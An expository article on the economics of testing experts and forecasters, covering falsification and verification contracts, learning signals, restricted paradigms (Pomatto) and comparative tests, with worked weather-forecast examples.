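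Once the expert has drawn a theory by lottery, it is as open to refutation as any other falsifiable theory. Falsifiability still distinguishes between theories that people offer honestly and want tested. But the expert who drew the theory was never likely to pay the fine, and a tester who buys it gets nothing of value. Olszewski and Sandroni point out in *A nonmanipulable test* that the tester could have run the same lottery without paying an expert.

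The tester could demand a much stronger theory, such as one that rules out either rain or dry weather on each day. An ignorant expert would soon have to pay the fine, but so would an informed expert, unless the weather were predictable with certainty.

### Paying when the data agree

Olszewski and Sandroni also consider the opposite approach, rewarding success. In a verification contract, the expert may pay a fee at the start, but once the data arrive, only the tester can pay. In a refutation contract, the tester may pay at the start, and afterwards only the expert can pay. The falsification contract is a refutation contract in which the expert pays only if an event that the theory declared impossible occurs.

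Suppose a tester charges an entry fee of 0.70 and pays 1 minus the squared error of a forecast for tomorrow. Rain counts as 1 and dry weather as 0. An ignorant expert who says 50% receives 0.75 whether or not it rains, for a sure profit of 0.05. A fee above 0.75 would remove that profit, but an expert who knows the chance of rain is 50% also receives 0.75, and so would not take the test either.

In general, verification contracts cannot screen out ignorant experts if payoffs are bounded and depend little on events in the remote future. If every informed expert would accept such a contract, an ignorant expert can find a lottery over theories that at least breaks even on every sequence of data. The proof uses the same minimax argument as the theorem on finite tests.

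These contracts can also discourage experts from acquiring knowledge. Suppose an ignorant expert can pay c to learn the true probabilities before the data arrive. In the example, the true chance of rain might turn out to be 50%, so the worst-case payoff from learning is 0.75 − c before the entry fee, while staying ignorant and saying 50% guarantees 0.75. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that under any verification contract that meets mild technical conditions, the expert prefers to stay uninformed, however small c is.

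Payment also fails to screen out ignorant experts when the tester pays 1 for passing a test that a true expert passes with probability 95%. If learning costs 0.01, an informed expert's expected net payoff is 0.94. The proof shows that some lottery over theories guarantees an ignorant expert an expected payoff of at least 0.945.

This conclusion relies heavily on worst-case evaluation. Suppose the expert in the first example considers every chance of rain from 0% to 100% equally likely. The expert then expects a payment of about 0.83 after learning the true chance and 0.75 without learning it, and so would pay up to 0.08 for the information. Worst-case evaluation ignores this gain because it counts only the case where the true chance is 50%, in which the information is worth nothing. In the falsification contract, the informed expert has nothing further to learn, and Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023)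 argue that falsifiability regains its power once the informed expert can learn more.

### Combining rewards and fines

A contract could both reward success and punish failure. *Contracts and uncertainty* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2007) gives an example with a single day of weather. An expert who says that rain is certain receives 1.1 if it rains and pays 0.4 if it stays dry. An expert who says that dry weather is certain faces the reverse. Every less extreme forecast also costs the expert at least 0.4 on one of the two outcomes, so no single forecast protects the expert from a loss.

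An ignorant expert can toss a coin between "certainly rain" and "certainly dry". Whatever the weather, this has a 50% chance of earning 1.1 and a 50% chance of losing 0.4, so the expected payoff is 0.35. An informed expert who knows that the chance of rain is 50%, and says so, expects only 0.1.

Olszewski and Sandroni extend this result to an unlimited number of days, provided that the payments for any given theory are limited and the expert values later payments less than earlier ones. If such a contract gives every informed expert an expected gain above some fixed minimum, an ignorant expert can also secure a gain on every sequence of data.

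### A refutation contract that screens

Without discounting, one kind of refutation contract separates the two types. It adds payments to the swan test from the previous section. The expert receives 0.1 for announcing a theory and pays a fine of 1 if the test rejects it. The test rejects a theory when the first black swan comes after m or more white ones. As before, the tester sets m for each theory so that a true expert fails at most 5% of the time.

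An informed expert who reports the truth receives 0.1 and expects to pay at most 0.05 in fines, so he gains at least 0.05 on average. An ignorant expert can choose a theory at random, but however he randomizes, some sequence of swans gives him at least a 90% chance of being fined. His expected payoff on that sequence is at most 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so he declines the offer if he judges it by its worst case.

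In the falsification contract, experts decide what to rule out. Different theories rule out different weather sequences, so any one sequence is unlikely to refute an expert who picks a theory at random. The swan contract instead lets the tester decide what kind of history leads to a fine. Theories then differ only in how long a run of white swans must be before a black swan refutes them, so a black swan after a long enough run refutes nearly all of them.

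The swan contract also requires only that the refuting event be unlikely according to the theory, not impossible as Popper required. Olszewski and Sandroni trace this idea to Antoine Cournot, who wrote in 1843 that an event with an infinitely small probability is physically impossible. An informed expert may therefore be fined through bad luck, but no longer has to lie to qualify for the reward. If the tester replaces the 5% with a much smaller number, the initial payment can be very small too, and reporting the truth becomes almost the best an informed expert can do.

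Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge as a weakness that the ignorant expert fails only on these particular histories. If a black swan appears early, or never, an expert whose theory has a large m pays nothing. Because such an expert receives 0.1 up front, they should accept unless they think the chance of a fine is at least 10%.

Anyone who believes in some probability law, however ill-founded, will accept the contract. They can announce that law and expect to pay the fine at most 5% of the time and gain at least 0.05. The contract therefore screens out only people who have no probabilities in mind.

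Discounting causes a more practical problem. Suppose the tester sees one swan a day and the expert discounts the future by 5% a year. An ignorant expert can announce that each swan is white with probability 99.99%. For this theory m is about 30,000, so the fine cannot fall due for 82 years. A fine of 1 due then has a present value of only about 0.015, so the expert gains at least 0.085 whatever color the swans are, without needing a lottery. To prevent this, the tester would have to make the fine grow with the delay, without any upper limit, and be able to collect it.

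### Rival experts and useful advice

Adding a second expert makes screening possible with bounded payments and a single observation. Barreras and Riascos (2019), in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, propose paying each expert according to how far their Brier score beats a rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose an expert receives 1 plus 100 times the difference between the rival's squared error and their own. An informed expert who tells the truth can expect to receive at least 1, because no rival has a lower expected error.

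Suppose an ignorant expert thinks that the chance of rain is either 70% or 40%. The safest forecast is 55%, but an informed rival would beat it by an expected 0.0225, which costs the expert 2.25 and leaves a worst-case payoff of −1.25. Choosing between 70% and 40% by coin toss lowers the worst-case payoff to −3.5. In the theorem on finite tests, the ignorant forecaster could rely on a mixture of the two rates because the tester had to treat the mixture as a possible truth. Here, the rival may know which rate is correct.

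But this works only if an ignorant expert fears that the rival is informed. Otherwise, two ignorant experts can both say 55% and each collect the bonus of 1. The tester also needs to know which rates an expert considers plausible, because the bonus has to be small compared with the gap between those rates. Barreras and Riascos suggest asking the experts for two such rates.

Another option is to make sure that hiring an ignorant expert does no harm, instead of trying to identify one. In *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, Olszewski and Peski consider a tester who uses the forecasts to make decisions and has a default action. The expert earns a wage plus a small share of any gain over the default. After a grace period, whose length the expert chooses at the start, the tester dismisses the expert for good if the average gain from the forecasts falls below the wage. An informed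 expert can choose a grace period long enough to make dismissal through bad luck unlikely. Even if the expert is ignorant, the tester's long-run average payoff is at least what the default would have earned.

This guarantee holds exactly only if both sides are infinitely patient, so that losses during the grace period do not count. If they discount future payoffs, a tester who wants to keep most of the gains from good advice must give the expert only a small share of them, but then the expert also bears only a small share of the losses from bad advice. Olszewski and Peski show that this conflict fades as both sides become more patient, provided that the tester can consult the expert in some periods and not in others. If an expert who stops forecasting can never return, the conflict remains however patient both sides are.

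## The case that falsification works when experts can learn

The falsification contract fails because a reward high enough to attract an informed expert whose urn is evenly mixed also attracts an ignorant expert who guesses. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023, revised 2026) shows that if an undecided expert can learn more before announcing a theory, the tester can offer a lower reward that informed experts still accept and ignorant ones refuse.

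### An informed expert with something left to learn

Olszewski and Sandroni assume that the informed expert knows the probabilities that generate the data. Whitmeyer and Zhang keep the same contract, with a reward u and a fine d, but assume that nobody knows these probabilities. Instead, there are several models, each of which might give the true probabilities. The informed expert has beliefs about the models, such as a 60% chance that the first is correct, and can pay for a signal, which is further evidence favoring one model over another. The ignorant expert has no such beliefs, cannot buy the signal, and judges the contract by its worst case.

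Imperfect knowledge on the expert's part would not by itself help the tester. In *Contracts and uncertainty*, Olszewski and Sandroni consider an informed expert who knows the chance of rain only to within a small margin. They show, under a mild assumption about payments, that an ignorant expert will accept any contract that every such informed expert would accept. The informed expert in their model cannot reduce the remaining doubt, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang's expert can pay to do so.

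Olszewski and Peski also consider an informed expert who has yet to learn the probabilities, but in their contracts the cost of learning matters only because the wage has to cover it. Their guarantee would hold even if ignorant experts had the same costs, whereas Whitmeyer and Zhang's result requires that only the informed expert can learn.

### A one-day example

Whitmeyer and Zhang's numerical example can be restated in terms of weather. Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow is either 1/3 or 2/3. An informed expert can pay 20 for a signal that indicates the correct chance with probability 3/4. The reward is 280 and the fine is 600. Since there are only two outcomes, an expert who accepts the contract must rule out either rain or dry weather.

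An informed expert who finds the two models equally plausible puts the chance of rain at 50%. Without the signal, this expert expects 280 − 600/2 = −20, whichever outcome they rule out.

If the expert buys the signal and it points to the wetter model, their confidence in that model rises to 3/4. The chance of rain, as they see it, is now

3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12.

The expert therefore rules out dry weather, which has a 5/12 chance of occurring. If the signal points to the drier model, the expert rules out rain, which then has the same 5/12 chance. Either way, the expected payoff is 280 − 600 × 5/12 − 20 = 10, so the expert accepts the contract.

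An ignorant expert who always ruled out rain would expect 280 − 400 = −120 if the wetter model were correct. Tossing a coin to decide what to rule out improves the worst case to 280 − 300 = −20. No other lottery does better, so the ignorant expert stays away.

### Why the contract can lose money at even odds

The tester wants every informed expert to accept, including those who lean toward one model. Let μ be the probability that an expert gives to the wetter model. The expert can choose among three plans, with these expected payoffs:

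- Rule out rain at once: 80 − 200μ.
- Rule out dry weather at once: 200μ − 120.
- Buy the signal and follow it: 10.

The third payoff is the same for every μ because the signal is equally reliable under both models. An expert who follows the signal pays the fine with probability 5/12 whichever model is correct.

The value function gives the expected payoff of the best plan at each belief:

V(μ) = max{80 − 200μ, 10, 200μ − 120}.

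Without the signal, the graph would be V-shaped, with its lowest point, −20, at μ = 1/2, and every expert with μ between 0.4 and 0.6 would refuse the contract. With the signal, the bottom of the V is flat at 10. Experts with μ between 0.35 and 0.65 buy the signal, and the others are confident enough to rule out an outcome without it. Every informed expert therefore expects at least 10.

The tester can therefore offer a contract that loses money at even odds, because an informed expert who starts at even odds will learn and move away from them. If learning were impossible, the reward would have to be at least 300 to keep the informed expert, and an ignorant expert could then break even by tossing a coin.

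The earlier impossibility proofs relied on the tester's promise to accept or reward even a mixture, such as "the chance is 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability". Here the tester makes no such promise. An informed expert may start out believing the mixture, but buys the signal before announcing anything. No informed experts put the chance of rain between about 46% and 54% when they announce a forecast.

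### The theorem and its conditions

Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that some combination of reward and fine attracts every informed expert and deters the ignorant one if three conditions hold:

- No outcome is the least likely one under every model.
- Near even odds, the informed expert can obtain a useful signal.
- The cost of the signal is bounded.

The proof uses the value function. With two outcomes, it goes roughly as follows:

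1. Without learning, an informed expert's payoff is lowest at even odds, where it equals the ignorant expert's payoff from a coin toss.
2. Near even odds, a useful signal can change which outcome the expert rules out. It therefore lowers the risk of the fine, and the gain in expected payoff is proportional to the size of the fine.
3. Because the cost of the signal is bounded, the tester can choose a fine large enough for the gain to exceed the cost.
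4. The tester then sets the reward just below the level at which the ignorant expert would break even. Informed experts whose beliefs are clearly away from even odds already expect a profit. Those close to even odds expect one after buying the signal.

The fourth step is why the signal needs to be useful only near even odds. If the tester in the example raised the reward from 280 to 299, only experts with μ between 0.495 and 0.505 would lose money if they didn't learn.

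The first condition prevents the ignorant expert from having an obvious choice. Suppose the chance of rain is either 20% or 40%. An informed expert who is certain of the 40% model does best by ruling out rain, so the reward must be at least 0.4 × 600 = 240 to attract that expert. But an ignorant expert who knows only that rain is the less likely outcome can also rule it out and will pay the fine at most 40% of the time, so a reward of 240 attracts the ignorant expert too.

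The second condition is restrictive. Suppose a third model, in which the chance of rain is exactly 50%, is also possible. An informed expert who is certain of this model has nothing left to learn and expects u − d/2, the same as an ignorant expert who tosses a coin, so no reward can attract one and deter the other. The tester must either know that this model is false or be willing to lose experts who would honestly report a 50% chance of rain.

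### How large the fine must be

In the example, an evenly divided expert who buys a signal at cost c expects u − 5d/12 − c. The ignorant expert expects u − d/2. For the first to accept and the second to refuse, the reward must satisfy

5d/12 + c ≤ u < d/2.

Such a reward exists only if the fine, d, is more than 12 times the cost of learning, c. With a cost of 20, the fine must be above 240. At exactly 240, both limits on the reward are 120, so no reward works. With a fine of 600, any reward from 270 up to but not including 300 works.

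The number 12 comes from the signal's effect on the risk of being fined, which falls from 1/2 to 5/12, a reduction of 1/12. In general, if learning reduces the risk from 1/2 to r, the fine must exceed c/(1/2 − r). The required fine rises quickly if the signal is unreliable or the models are close together:

| Possible chances of rain | Reliability of the signal | Risk of the fine after learning | The fine must exceed |
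|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 or 2/3 | 100% | 33.3% | 6 times the cost |
| 1/3 or 2/3 | 75% | 41.7% | 12 times the cost |
| 1/3 or 2/3 | 60% | 46.7% | 30 times the cost |
| 45% or 55% | 75% | 47.5% | 40 times the cost |
| 49% or 51% | 75% | 49.5% | 200 times the cost |

A larger fine helps the tester here because it makes learning more valuable to the expert without making it more expensive. A larger fine did not help in the contract with unlimited data, because an ignorant expert could respond by ruling out longer sequences of weather.

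The same response would defeat the contract in the example if the tester allowed it. Suppose an expert could satisfy the contract by ruling out one weather record for the next two days, such as "rain on both days". An ignorant expert who picked one of the four possible records at random would pay the fine a quarter of the time and expect to gain 280 − 150 = 130. The tester must therefore fix the list of outcomes in advance and set the reward according to the list's length.

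### What the tester gets for the money

The tester in the example receives a single statement, either "it will not rain" or "it will not stay dry". Taken literally, either statement is false, since rain and dry weather are both possible under both models. A tester who understands the contract can infer only which outcome the expert thinks is less likely. "It will not rain" may come from an expert who is certain that the chance of rain is 1/3, or from one who still puts it at 46% after seeing the signal.

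For some decisions this is enough. Suppose the tester must choose between an indoor and an outdoor event, and the right choice is worth G more than the wrong one. A tester who tosses a coin is right half the time. With advice from an expert who started out evenly divided, the tester is right 7/12 of the time, which is worth an extra G/12 on average. The tester pays this expert an average of 30 after fines, so the advice is worth buying if G is more than 360.

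The forecast "It will not stay dry" is less useful to a tester who would move the event indoors only if the chance of rain were above 60%. It could mean a chance of 54% or 67%, and the tester should move the event only in the second case.

If there are more than two outcomes, the expert may give probabilities for all the outcomes that aren't ruled out. But the payment depends only on whether a ruled-out outcome occurs, so the expert has no incentive to spend money on getting those probabilities right.

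Even with two outcomes, the contract encourages only undecided experts to learn. An expert who is 70% confident in the wetter model expects a payoff of 20 from ruling out dry weather at once, but only 10 from buying the signal first. If that confidence is misplaced, the tester gets bad advice that the cheap signal might have prevented.

Still, Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract removes one source of waste. Olszewski and Peski observe that to make a contract profitable for every informed expert, the tester must pay even those whose forecasts lead to the action the tester would have taken anyway. They solve this by letting such experts decline the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract still attracts every informed expert, but an expert with nothing definite to report must learn something before profiting from it.

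### If the ignorant expert can buy the signal

The ignorant expert in the example refuses the contract only because they cannot get the signal. If they could also buy the signal for 20 and follow it, they would expect a payoff of 10 whichever model was correct, so they would not need any prior beliefs to accept. Their worst-case payoff would rise from −20 to 10. The contract therefore separates people who can learn from people who cannot. Initial knowledge makes no difference to an expert who intends to follow the signal.

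This may not trouble the tester. An ignorant expert who buys the signal and follows it gives the same advice as an informed expert who started out evenly divided, and is right equally often. If anyone can buy the signal, the contract no longer solves what economists call adverse selection, the problem of attracting the wrong people. But it still addresses moral hazard, the problem of getting the people one hires to make an effort, because it gives experts a reason to do the work. It would do neither if the information only helped an expert avoid the fine, as leaked test items might.

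The tester can still screen out people for whom learning is more expensive. With a reward of 280, anyone who can get the signal for 30 or less will accept, and a worst-case expert who would have to pay more will refuse. Lowering the reward to 270 reduces the limit to 20. The tester needs a fairly accurate idea of what learning costs an informed expert, because a reward slightly too low drives that expert away as well.

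Weaker information can also be enough for an ignorant expert to accept the contract. Suppose they have a free hint that points to the correct model 60% of the time. If they follow it, they will pay the fine with probability 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 7/15, so their expected profit is 280 − 280 = 0. With any better hint, their expected profit would be positive. As with the swan contract, someone with a confident but baseless belief would accept without a hint.

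One defense of Whitmeyer and Zhang's assumption is that interpreting evidence often takes expertise. An amateur can buy the same satellite images as a meteorologist and still not know which model they support. The assumption is less convincing when the signal is easy to read, as with a published forecast or the result of a standard test that anyone can run.

### Why this expert wants to learn

Whitmeyer and Zhang's result does not contradict Olszewski and Sandroni's theorem that an expert prefers to stay uninformed, however little it costs to learn. The theorem is proved only for verification contracts, and the proof relies on a form of continuity that nonnegative payments guarantee and fines can destroy. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract uses a fine, so the theorem does not apply to it.

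The main difference, though, is that Olszewski and Sandroni allow every probability law. Their worst-case expert would also refuse to pay for knowledge under a falsification contract for one day of weather, because the chance of rain might turn out to be exactly 50%.

If the chance must be either 1/3 or 2/3, that cannot happen. With a reward of 280 and a fine of 600, an expert who learns the correct model for certain expects 280 − 200 = 80 before the cost of learning. An expert who chooses between the models by coin toss expects −20. Even an expert who considers only the worst case would pay up to the difference, 100, to learn the correct model.

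Restricting the models in this way can also make verification contracts work. Suppose the tester charges an entry fee of 7,520 and pays 10,000 × (1 − the squared error of the forecast). An ignorant expert gets the best worst-case result by forecasting 50%, which pays 7,500 and so loses 20. An informed expert who buys the same signal for 20 and then announces 7/12 or 5/12 receives about 7,569 on average, leaving a profit of about 29 after the fee and the cost of the signal, whichever model is correct.

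This contract separates the two types just as the falsification contract does, without requiring anyone to call a possible outcome impossible. The tester also receives a probability instead of a bare prediction. So in this example, falsifiability has no special power to screen experts. Both contracts work because only the informed expert can learn, and because the possible models exclude a chance of exactly 50%.

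## The case that restricted claims can be tested

A pass-or-fail test can also regain its ability to screen out ignorant forecasters if the tester limits which theories they may announce. The proof that an ignorant forecaster can pass every finite test assumes that the set of allowed theories, called the paradigm, is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. If the tester refuses mixtures, the forecaster can no longer announce the theories least likely to fail the test.

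Suppose the tester will consider only two theories, that the daily probability of rain is 70% or that it is 40%. After 100 days, the tester accepts the 70% theory if at least 56 days were rainy and the 40% theory otherwise. A true expert fails this test about once in a thousand times. Ignorant forecasters who choose between the theories at random, whatever odds they use, can't guarantee themselves more than about an even chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni use a two-theory example of this kind to show that their impossibility theorem does not extend to non-convex paradigms.

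A forecaster who gains 10 by passing and loses 5 if rejected will still take the test with an even chance of passing. But if there are 20 theories and the data can tell them all apart, the best lottery guarantees only a 5% chance of passing. Its worst-case expected payoff is then 10 × 0.05 − 5 × 0.95 = −4.25, so the forecaster does not take the test.

### When a paradigm is testable

Pomatto calls a paradigm testable if, for every ε > 0, the tester can find a test with these properties:

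- The test accepts the truth, with a risk of wrongful rejection of at most ε.
- For every lottery over theories, the paradigm contains some law under which the lottery passes with probability at most ε.
- The test reaches its verdict after a number of periods that the tester knows in advance. The number may differ from theory to theory.

Whether such tests exist depends on the total-variation distance between laws, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two laws give to the same event:

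‖P − Q‖ = sup |P(E) − Q(E)|, taken over all events E.

If the chance of rain on a single day is 70% under P and 40% under Q, the distance between P and Q is 0.3. Over two days, the difference in probability is largest for "rain on both days", which has probability 49% under P and 16% under Q, so the distance is 0.33. Over 100 days, "at least 56 rainy days" is nearly certain under P and nearly impossible under Q, and the distance is about 0.998, out of a maximum of 1.

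Now imagine a Bayesian observer who has a prior μ over the laws in the paradigm and forecasts by averaging them. Call this average forecast Q_μ. Pomatto proves that a paradigm is testable if and only if, for every ε > 0, there is a prior μ such that

‖Q_μ − P‖ ≥ 1 − ε for every law P in the paradigm.

In other words, there must be some possible observer who accepts the paradigm but is unsure which of its laws is true, and whose forecast is therefore very different from every theory the paradigm allows. The observer's prior may also give weight to limits of those laws.

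With only two theories, the average forecast puts at least half its weight on one of them, so its distance from that theory cannot exceed 1/2. With 20 equally weighted theories, the distance can reach 0.95. Suppose the tester allows every fixed rate of rain from 0% to 100%. An observer who considers all rates equally likely gives no weight to any single rate, and with unlimited data the distance is 1. The paradigm of independent days with one fixed rate is therefore testable, but the smaller paradigm with only two rates is not. Shortening the list of permitted theories can make a test worse because it is easier to guess from a short list.

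### Beating an imaginary Bayesian

The tester also uses the prior μ to build the test. The forecaster announces a law P from the paradigm and passes if P gave the observed data a higher probability than Q_μ did. Q_μ is the forecast of a hypothetical Bayesian with prior μ, so nobody has to hold that prior.

The test is easy to calculate for fixed rates of rain. Over 100 days, a Bayesian who considers all rates equally likely assigns the same probability, 1/101, to every number of rainy days from 0 to 100. The forecaster passes if the announced rate gives the actual number of rainy days a probability higher than 1/101. A forecaster who announces 70% passes if between 61 and 79 days are rainy. If the rate is 70%, this happens about 96% of the time.

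No announced rate passes for more than 21 of the 101 possible numbers. If all the numbers were equally likely, as the Bayesian believes, nobody could pass with a probability above about 21%, with or without a lottery. The Bayesian's forecast is an average over the possible rates, so for any lottery there is at least one rate under which the probability of passing is no more than about 21%. With 10,000 days, the limit falls to about 3%.

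A forecaster can beat a fixed benchmark by declaring one randomly chosen weather history impossible. That trick fails here because the law the forecaster would need to announce does not have a fixed rate of rain, so the tester rejects it immediately.

The converse half of Pomatto's theorem uses the minimax theorem. If a test defeats every lottery, there is a single mixture of the permitted laws under which every lottery does badly. That mixture cannot belong to the paradigm, since the forecaster could then announce it and pass. It is also far from every permitted law, because each permitted law passes with probability at least 1 − ε when it is true but at most ε under the mixture.

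Pomatto also shows that no other kind of test does better with the same data. Under the classical Neyman–Pearson lemma, a likelihood-ratio test between two given hypotheses minimizes the risk of wrongly accepting the first for a given risk of wrongly rejecting it. In Pomatto's version, the forecaster chooses the first hypothesis by announcing a law, and the tester chooses the second by picking the prior. For any paradigm, number of observations and tolerated risk of failing a true expert, some likelihood-ratio test minimizes the chance of passing that an ignorant forecaster can guarantee. The required ratio may differ from law to law. The result holds even for untestable paradigms, though the best test for them may still be poor.

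The swan test deterred only people who had no idea what the data would look like. With fixed rates, the tester can also deter someone with a rough idea, but needs more data. A forecaster who knows only that the rate of rain is between 65% and 75% can say 70% and pass a 100-day test at least 80% of the time. To pass a 10,000-day test with the same forecast, the number of rainy days has to be within about 140 of 7,000, so the forecaster is almost certain to fail if the true rate is 65%. Picking a rate at random from the range raises the chance of passing that the forecaster can count on, whatever the true rate, to only about a quarter, and more data would push it toward zero.

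*Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart 2009) compares the expert with the tester, who is a Bayesian. Under the tester's prior, the test is very likely to distinguish informed experts from uninformed ones. It rejects informed experts when the tester would quickly have learned the true probabilities without them, which is probably an acceptable loss for the tester.

### Claims that the rate is uncertain

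Enlarging the paradigm to the set of exchangeable laws protects the ignorant forecaster again. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable law for an endless sequence of days is a mixture of fixed rates, as if a lottery had picked the rate of rain before the first day. Under this paradigm, a forecaster may claim that the rate is 70%, or that every rate is equally likely.

The second announcement is the imaginary Bayesian's forecast. It is now inside the paradigm, so the tester has promised to accept it with a probability of, say, 95% if it is true. The forecast makes all 101 possible numbers of rainy days equally likely, so a tester who looks only at the number can reject the forecast for at most five of them. The tester might choose 48 to 52, which would catch the forecaster 38% of the time if the rate was 50%. But the forecaster can choose at random among many mixtures of rates. Exchangeable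 laws form a convex and compact set, so by the finite-test theorem some such lottery passes almost 95% of the time at every rate.

A single sequence with 70% rainy days fits equally well with a rate that was always 70% and a rate that a lottery happened to set at 70%, so the tester cannot distinguish the two by collecting more weather data. To rule out the lottery, the tester has to require that experts know the rate, which turns away an honest expert who knows only that it lies between 65% and 75%. A tester faces the same choice if a developer claims that a system's failure rate is uncertain.

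The tester could compromise by asking experts for a range of rates exactly 10 percentage points wide, with every rate in the range equally likely. A Bayesian who considers all rates from 0% to 100% equally likely gives any such range a probability of 10%, so with unlimited data the distance between the Bayesian's law and every permitted law is 0.9. An ignorant forecaster who picks one of ten ranges at random can then guarantee only about a 10% chance of passing. A tester might accept that risk, although the paradigm is not testable in Pomatto's strict sense, because under any prior some range of that width has a probability of at least 10%, and the distance from that range's law cannot exceed 0.9.

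Experts can also avoid commitment by doubting every general claim. In *Claim Validation*, Al-Najjar, Pomatto and Sandroni (2014) start from Hume's argument that no amount of evidence can validate a claim such as "all swans are white". They prove that ignorant experts can avoid rejection if they are allowed to remain skeptical of such claims, but that the tester can reject them if they must accept that a claim with enough evidence behind it is probably true.

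For example, an expert not bound by the rule can say that each swan is white with probability 99%, independently of the others. This theory gives "all swans are white" a probability of zero no matter how many white swans appear. An expert bound by the rule would have to endorse the claim after a long enough run of white swans, and a black swan after that would count against them. Hume's skepticism about induction may be logically sound, but a tester who allows it gives ignorant experts a way to avoid failing the test.

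### How much the tester must exclude

A testable paradigm can still be very large. For example, Olszewski and Sandroni exclude only theories whose daily forecasts stay too close to 50%. They permit a theory if the average of (f_t − 0.5)² over m days is above a cutoff δ, where f_t is the forecast for day t. An expert passes if the theory made the data at least K times as likely as fair coin tosses would.

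Suppose K is 20 and the cutoff is just below 0.01, so forecasts must typically differ from 50% by about 10 percentage points or more. An expert who correctly says 60% every day needs roughly 520 days to pass with probability 95%. If the weather were a series of fair coin tosses, no announcement could pass more than 5% of the time. For any lottery, there must therefore be some weather history on which it passes at most 5% of the time. The paradigm includes the theory that this history is certain to occur, so the lottery is likely to fail under a permitted law.

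A tester who knew only that the true law belonged to this paradigm could never work out the law from the data alone, so an informed expert who passes provides something the tester could not have found unaided. The drawback is that the tester rejects, without looking at any data, an expert who honestly says that rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract had a similar drawback, since the tester had to know that the chance of rain was not exactly 50%.

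The tester must make some exclusion of this kind, but can choose which possible truths to exclude. Pomatto shows that the tester can choose any law as a benchmark, admit every law whose distance from it is above 1 − ε, and have a test that works up to an error of ε. No larger paradigm that contains this one is testable.

Admitting only theories close to an accepted model does not make claims testable. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent describe decision makers who start from such a model, the baseline, and consider only laws that are hard to distinguish from it. Pomatto proves that no paradigm of this kind is testable if it includes the baseline. An average of laws close to the baseline is also close to it, so the imaginary Bayesian's forecast is never far enough from the baseline. An ignorant forecaster can therefore announce the baseline itself.

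A paradigm can be testable even if each day's weather depends on earlier days. Pomatto shows that the paradigm of Markov processes, in which the chance of rain tomorrow depends only on today's weather, is testable. So are many paradigms in which the distant past gradually stops mattering, provided they contain enough laws that make different predictions about the distant future.

If a paradigm is testable by a fixed deadline, the tester does not need a complete theory. The likelihood-ratio test uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the weather that occurred, which the tester can find by multiplying the daily forecasts. A weather service that publishes one forecast a day could therefore take the test, although daily forecasts are not enough without a restricted paradigm.

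### Payments under a restricted paradigm

Payments can tell informed experts from uninformed ones under weaker conditions than a pass-or-fail test needs. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) studies contracts for experts whose reports must come from a known set of probability laws. According to Pomatto's summary, these contracts can screen out uninformed experts if and only if that set is not convex.

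Suppose the chance of rain tomorrow must be either below 25% or above 75%, with no restriction on later days. The set of allowed probabilities is not convex, because the average of 10% and 90% is 50%, which is excluded. The tester can charge a fee of 0.78 and pay 1 minus the squared error of the forecast for tomorrow. An informed expert expects to receive more than 0.81, so takes the test and expects a profit. An ignorant expert can guarantee at most 0.75, by forecasting 50%, so declines the test.

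Pomatto uses the same set as an example of an untestable paradigm. For any prior the imaginary Bayesian has, some permitted law makes nearly the same forecast for tomorrow and the same forecasts for every later day. The distance between the prior and that law never exceeds about 0.25. A contract can turn this small difference into a profit for one expert and a loss for the other, but a good pass-or-fail test needs informed experts to pass nearly always and ignorant ones to risk nearly certain failure.

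A paradigm can also be convex and still testable, as with the learnable theories for which Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues designed a test in 2010. This does not contradict the finite-test theorem, which requires the paradigm to be compact as well.

Babaioff and colleagues argue that an expert who knows the true probabilities is not necessarily valuable. If a tester already assumes a 50% chance of rain, an expert who truthfully confirms it does not improve any decision. A contract that attracts this expert will also attract ignorant ones. In the example, every informed expert moves such a tester's forecast by more than 25 percentage points, so the tester can pay only for forecasts that differ from what it already assumed.

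### Comparing several experts

A tester who knows that one of several experts is informed does not need to restrict claims. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that multiplies the probabilities each expert gave to the observed outcomes and chooses the expert with the highest product. If the chance of rain is 70% every day, and one expert forecasts 70% while a rival forecasts 50%, then after 100 days with 70 rainy ones the informed expert's product is about 3,700 times the rival's.

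An informed expert is unlikely to lose the comparison badly. Whatever a rival does, there is at most a 5% chance that the product of the probabilities the rival gave to the actual outcomes will ever be 20 times the informed expert's. Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that an uninformed expert is unlikely to win without forecasts that are close to the truth in all but a fixed number of periods.

That exception covers a rival who announces the mixture "70% forever or 40% forever, with equal probability". If the true chance of rain is 70% every day, this rival's daily forecasts soon approach 70%, because the rival can learn from the weather which rate is correct. The informed expert's lead then settles at only about 2 to 1. The tester may struggle to tell the two apart, but by then both would give good advice.

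Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why a rival changes the impossibility result. If a secret coin toss sets the rate, the toss and the weather together follow a single law, the mixture. A forecaster who takes the test alone can announce the mixture as the truth. But a rival who saw how the coin fell can announce the rate itself, so the mixture is no longer the best available account of the data.

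Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, extend the calibration test instead. Their cross-calibration test groups days by the combination of forecasts the experts gave and checks each expert's calibration within each group. If one expert says 40% and another says 30% on the same days, the share of rainy days cannot match both. An ignorant forecaster can arrange to be calibrated over all the days on which they said 30%, but this test splits those days by the rival's forecasts and requires the forecaster to be calibrated in each smaller group.

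A true expert passes the cross-calibration test with probability one, whatever the others do. A false expert who is tested alongside a true one fails with probability one under all but a topologically small set of true laws. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, cross-calibration may have no fixed limit on how long it takes to identify the false expert.

Comparing experts is a much weaker test if none of them is informed. Suppose one expert forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, another forecasts 10%, and it rains on 70% of days. The likelihood comparison overwhelmingly favors the first expert, who knows nothing. Feinberg and Stewart note that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test cannot stop experts from manipulating it together. *Manipulability of Comparative Tests* (Sandroni and Olszewski, 2009) also examines how experts can manipulate such comparisons.

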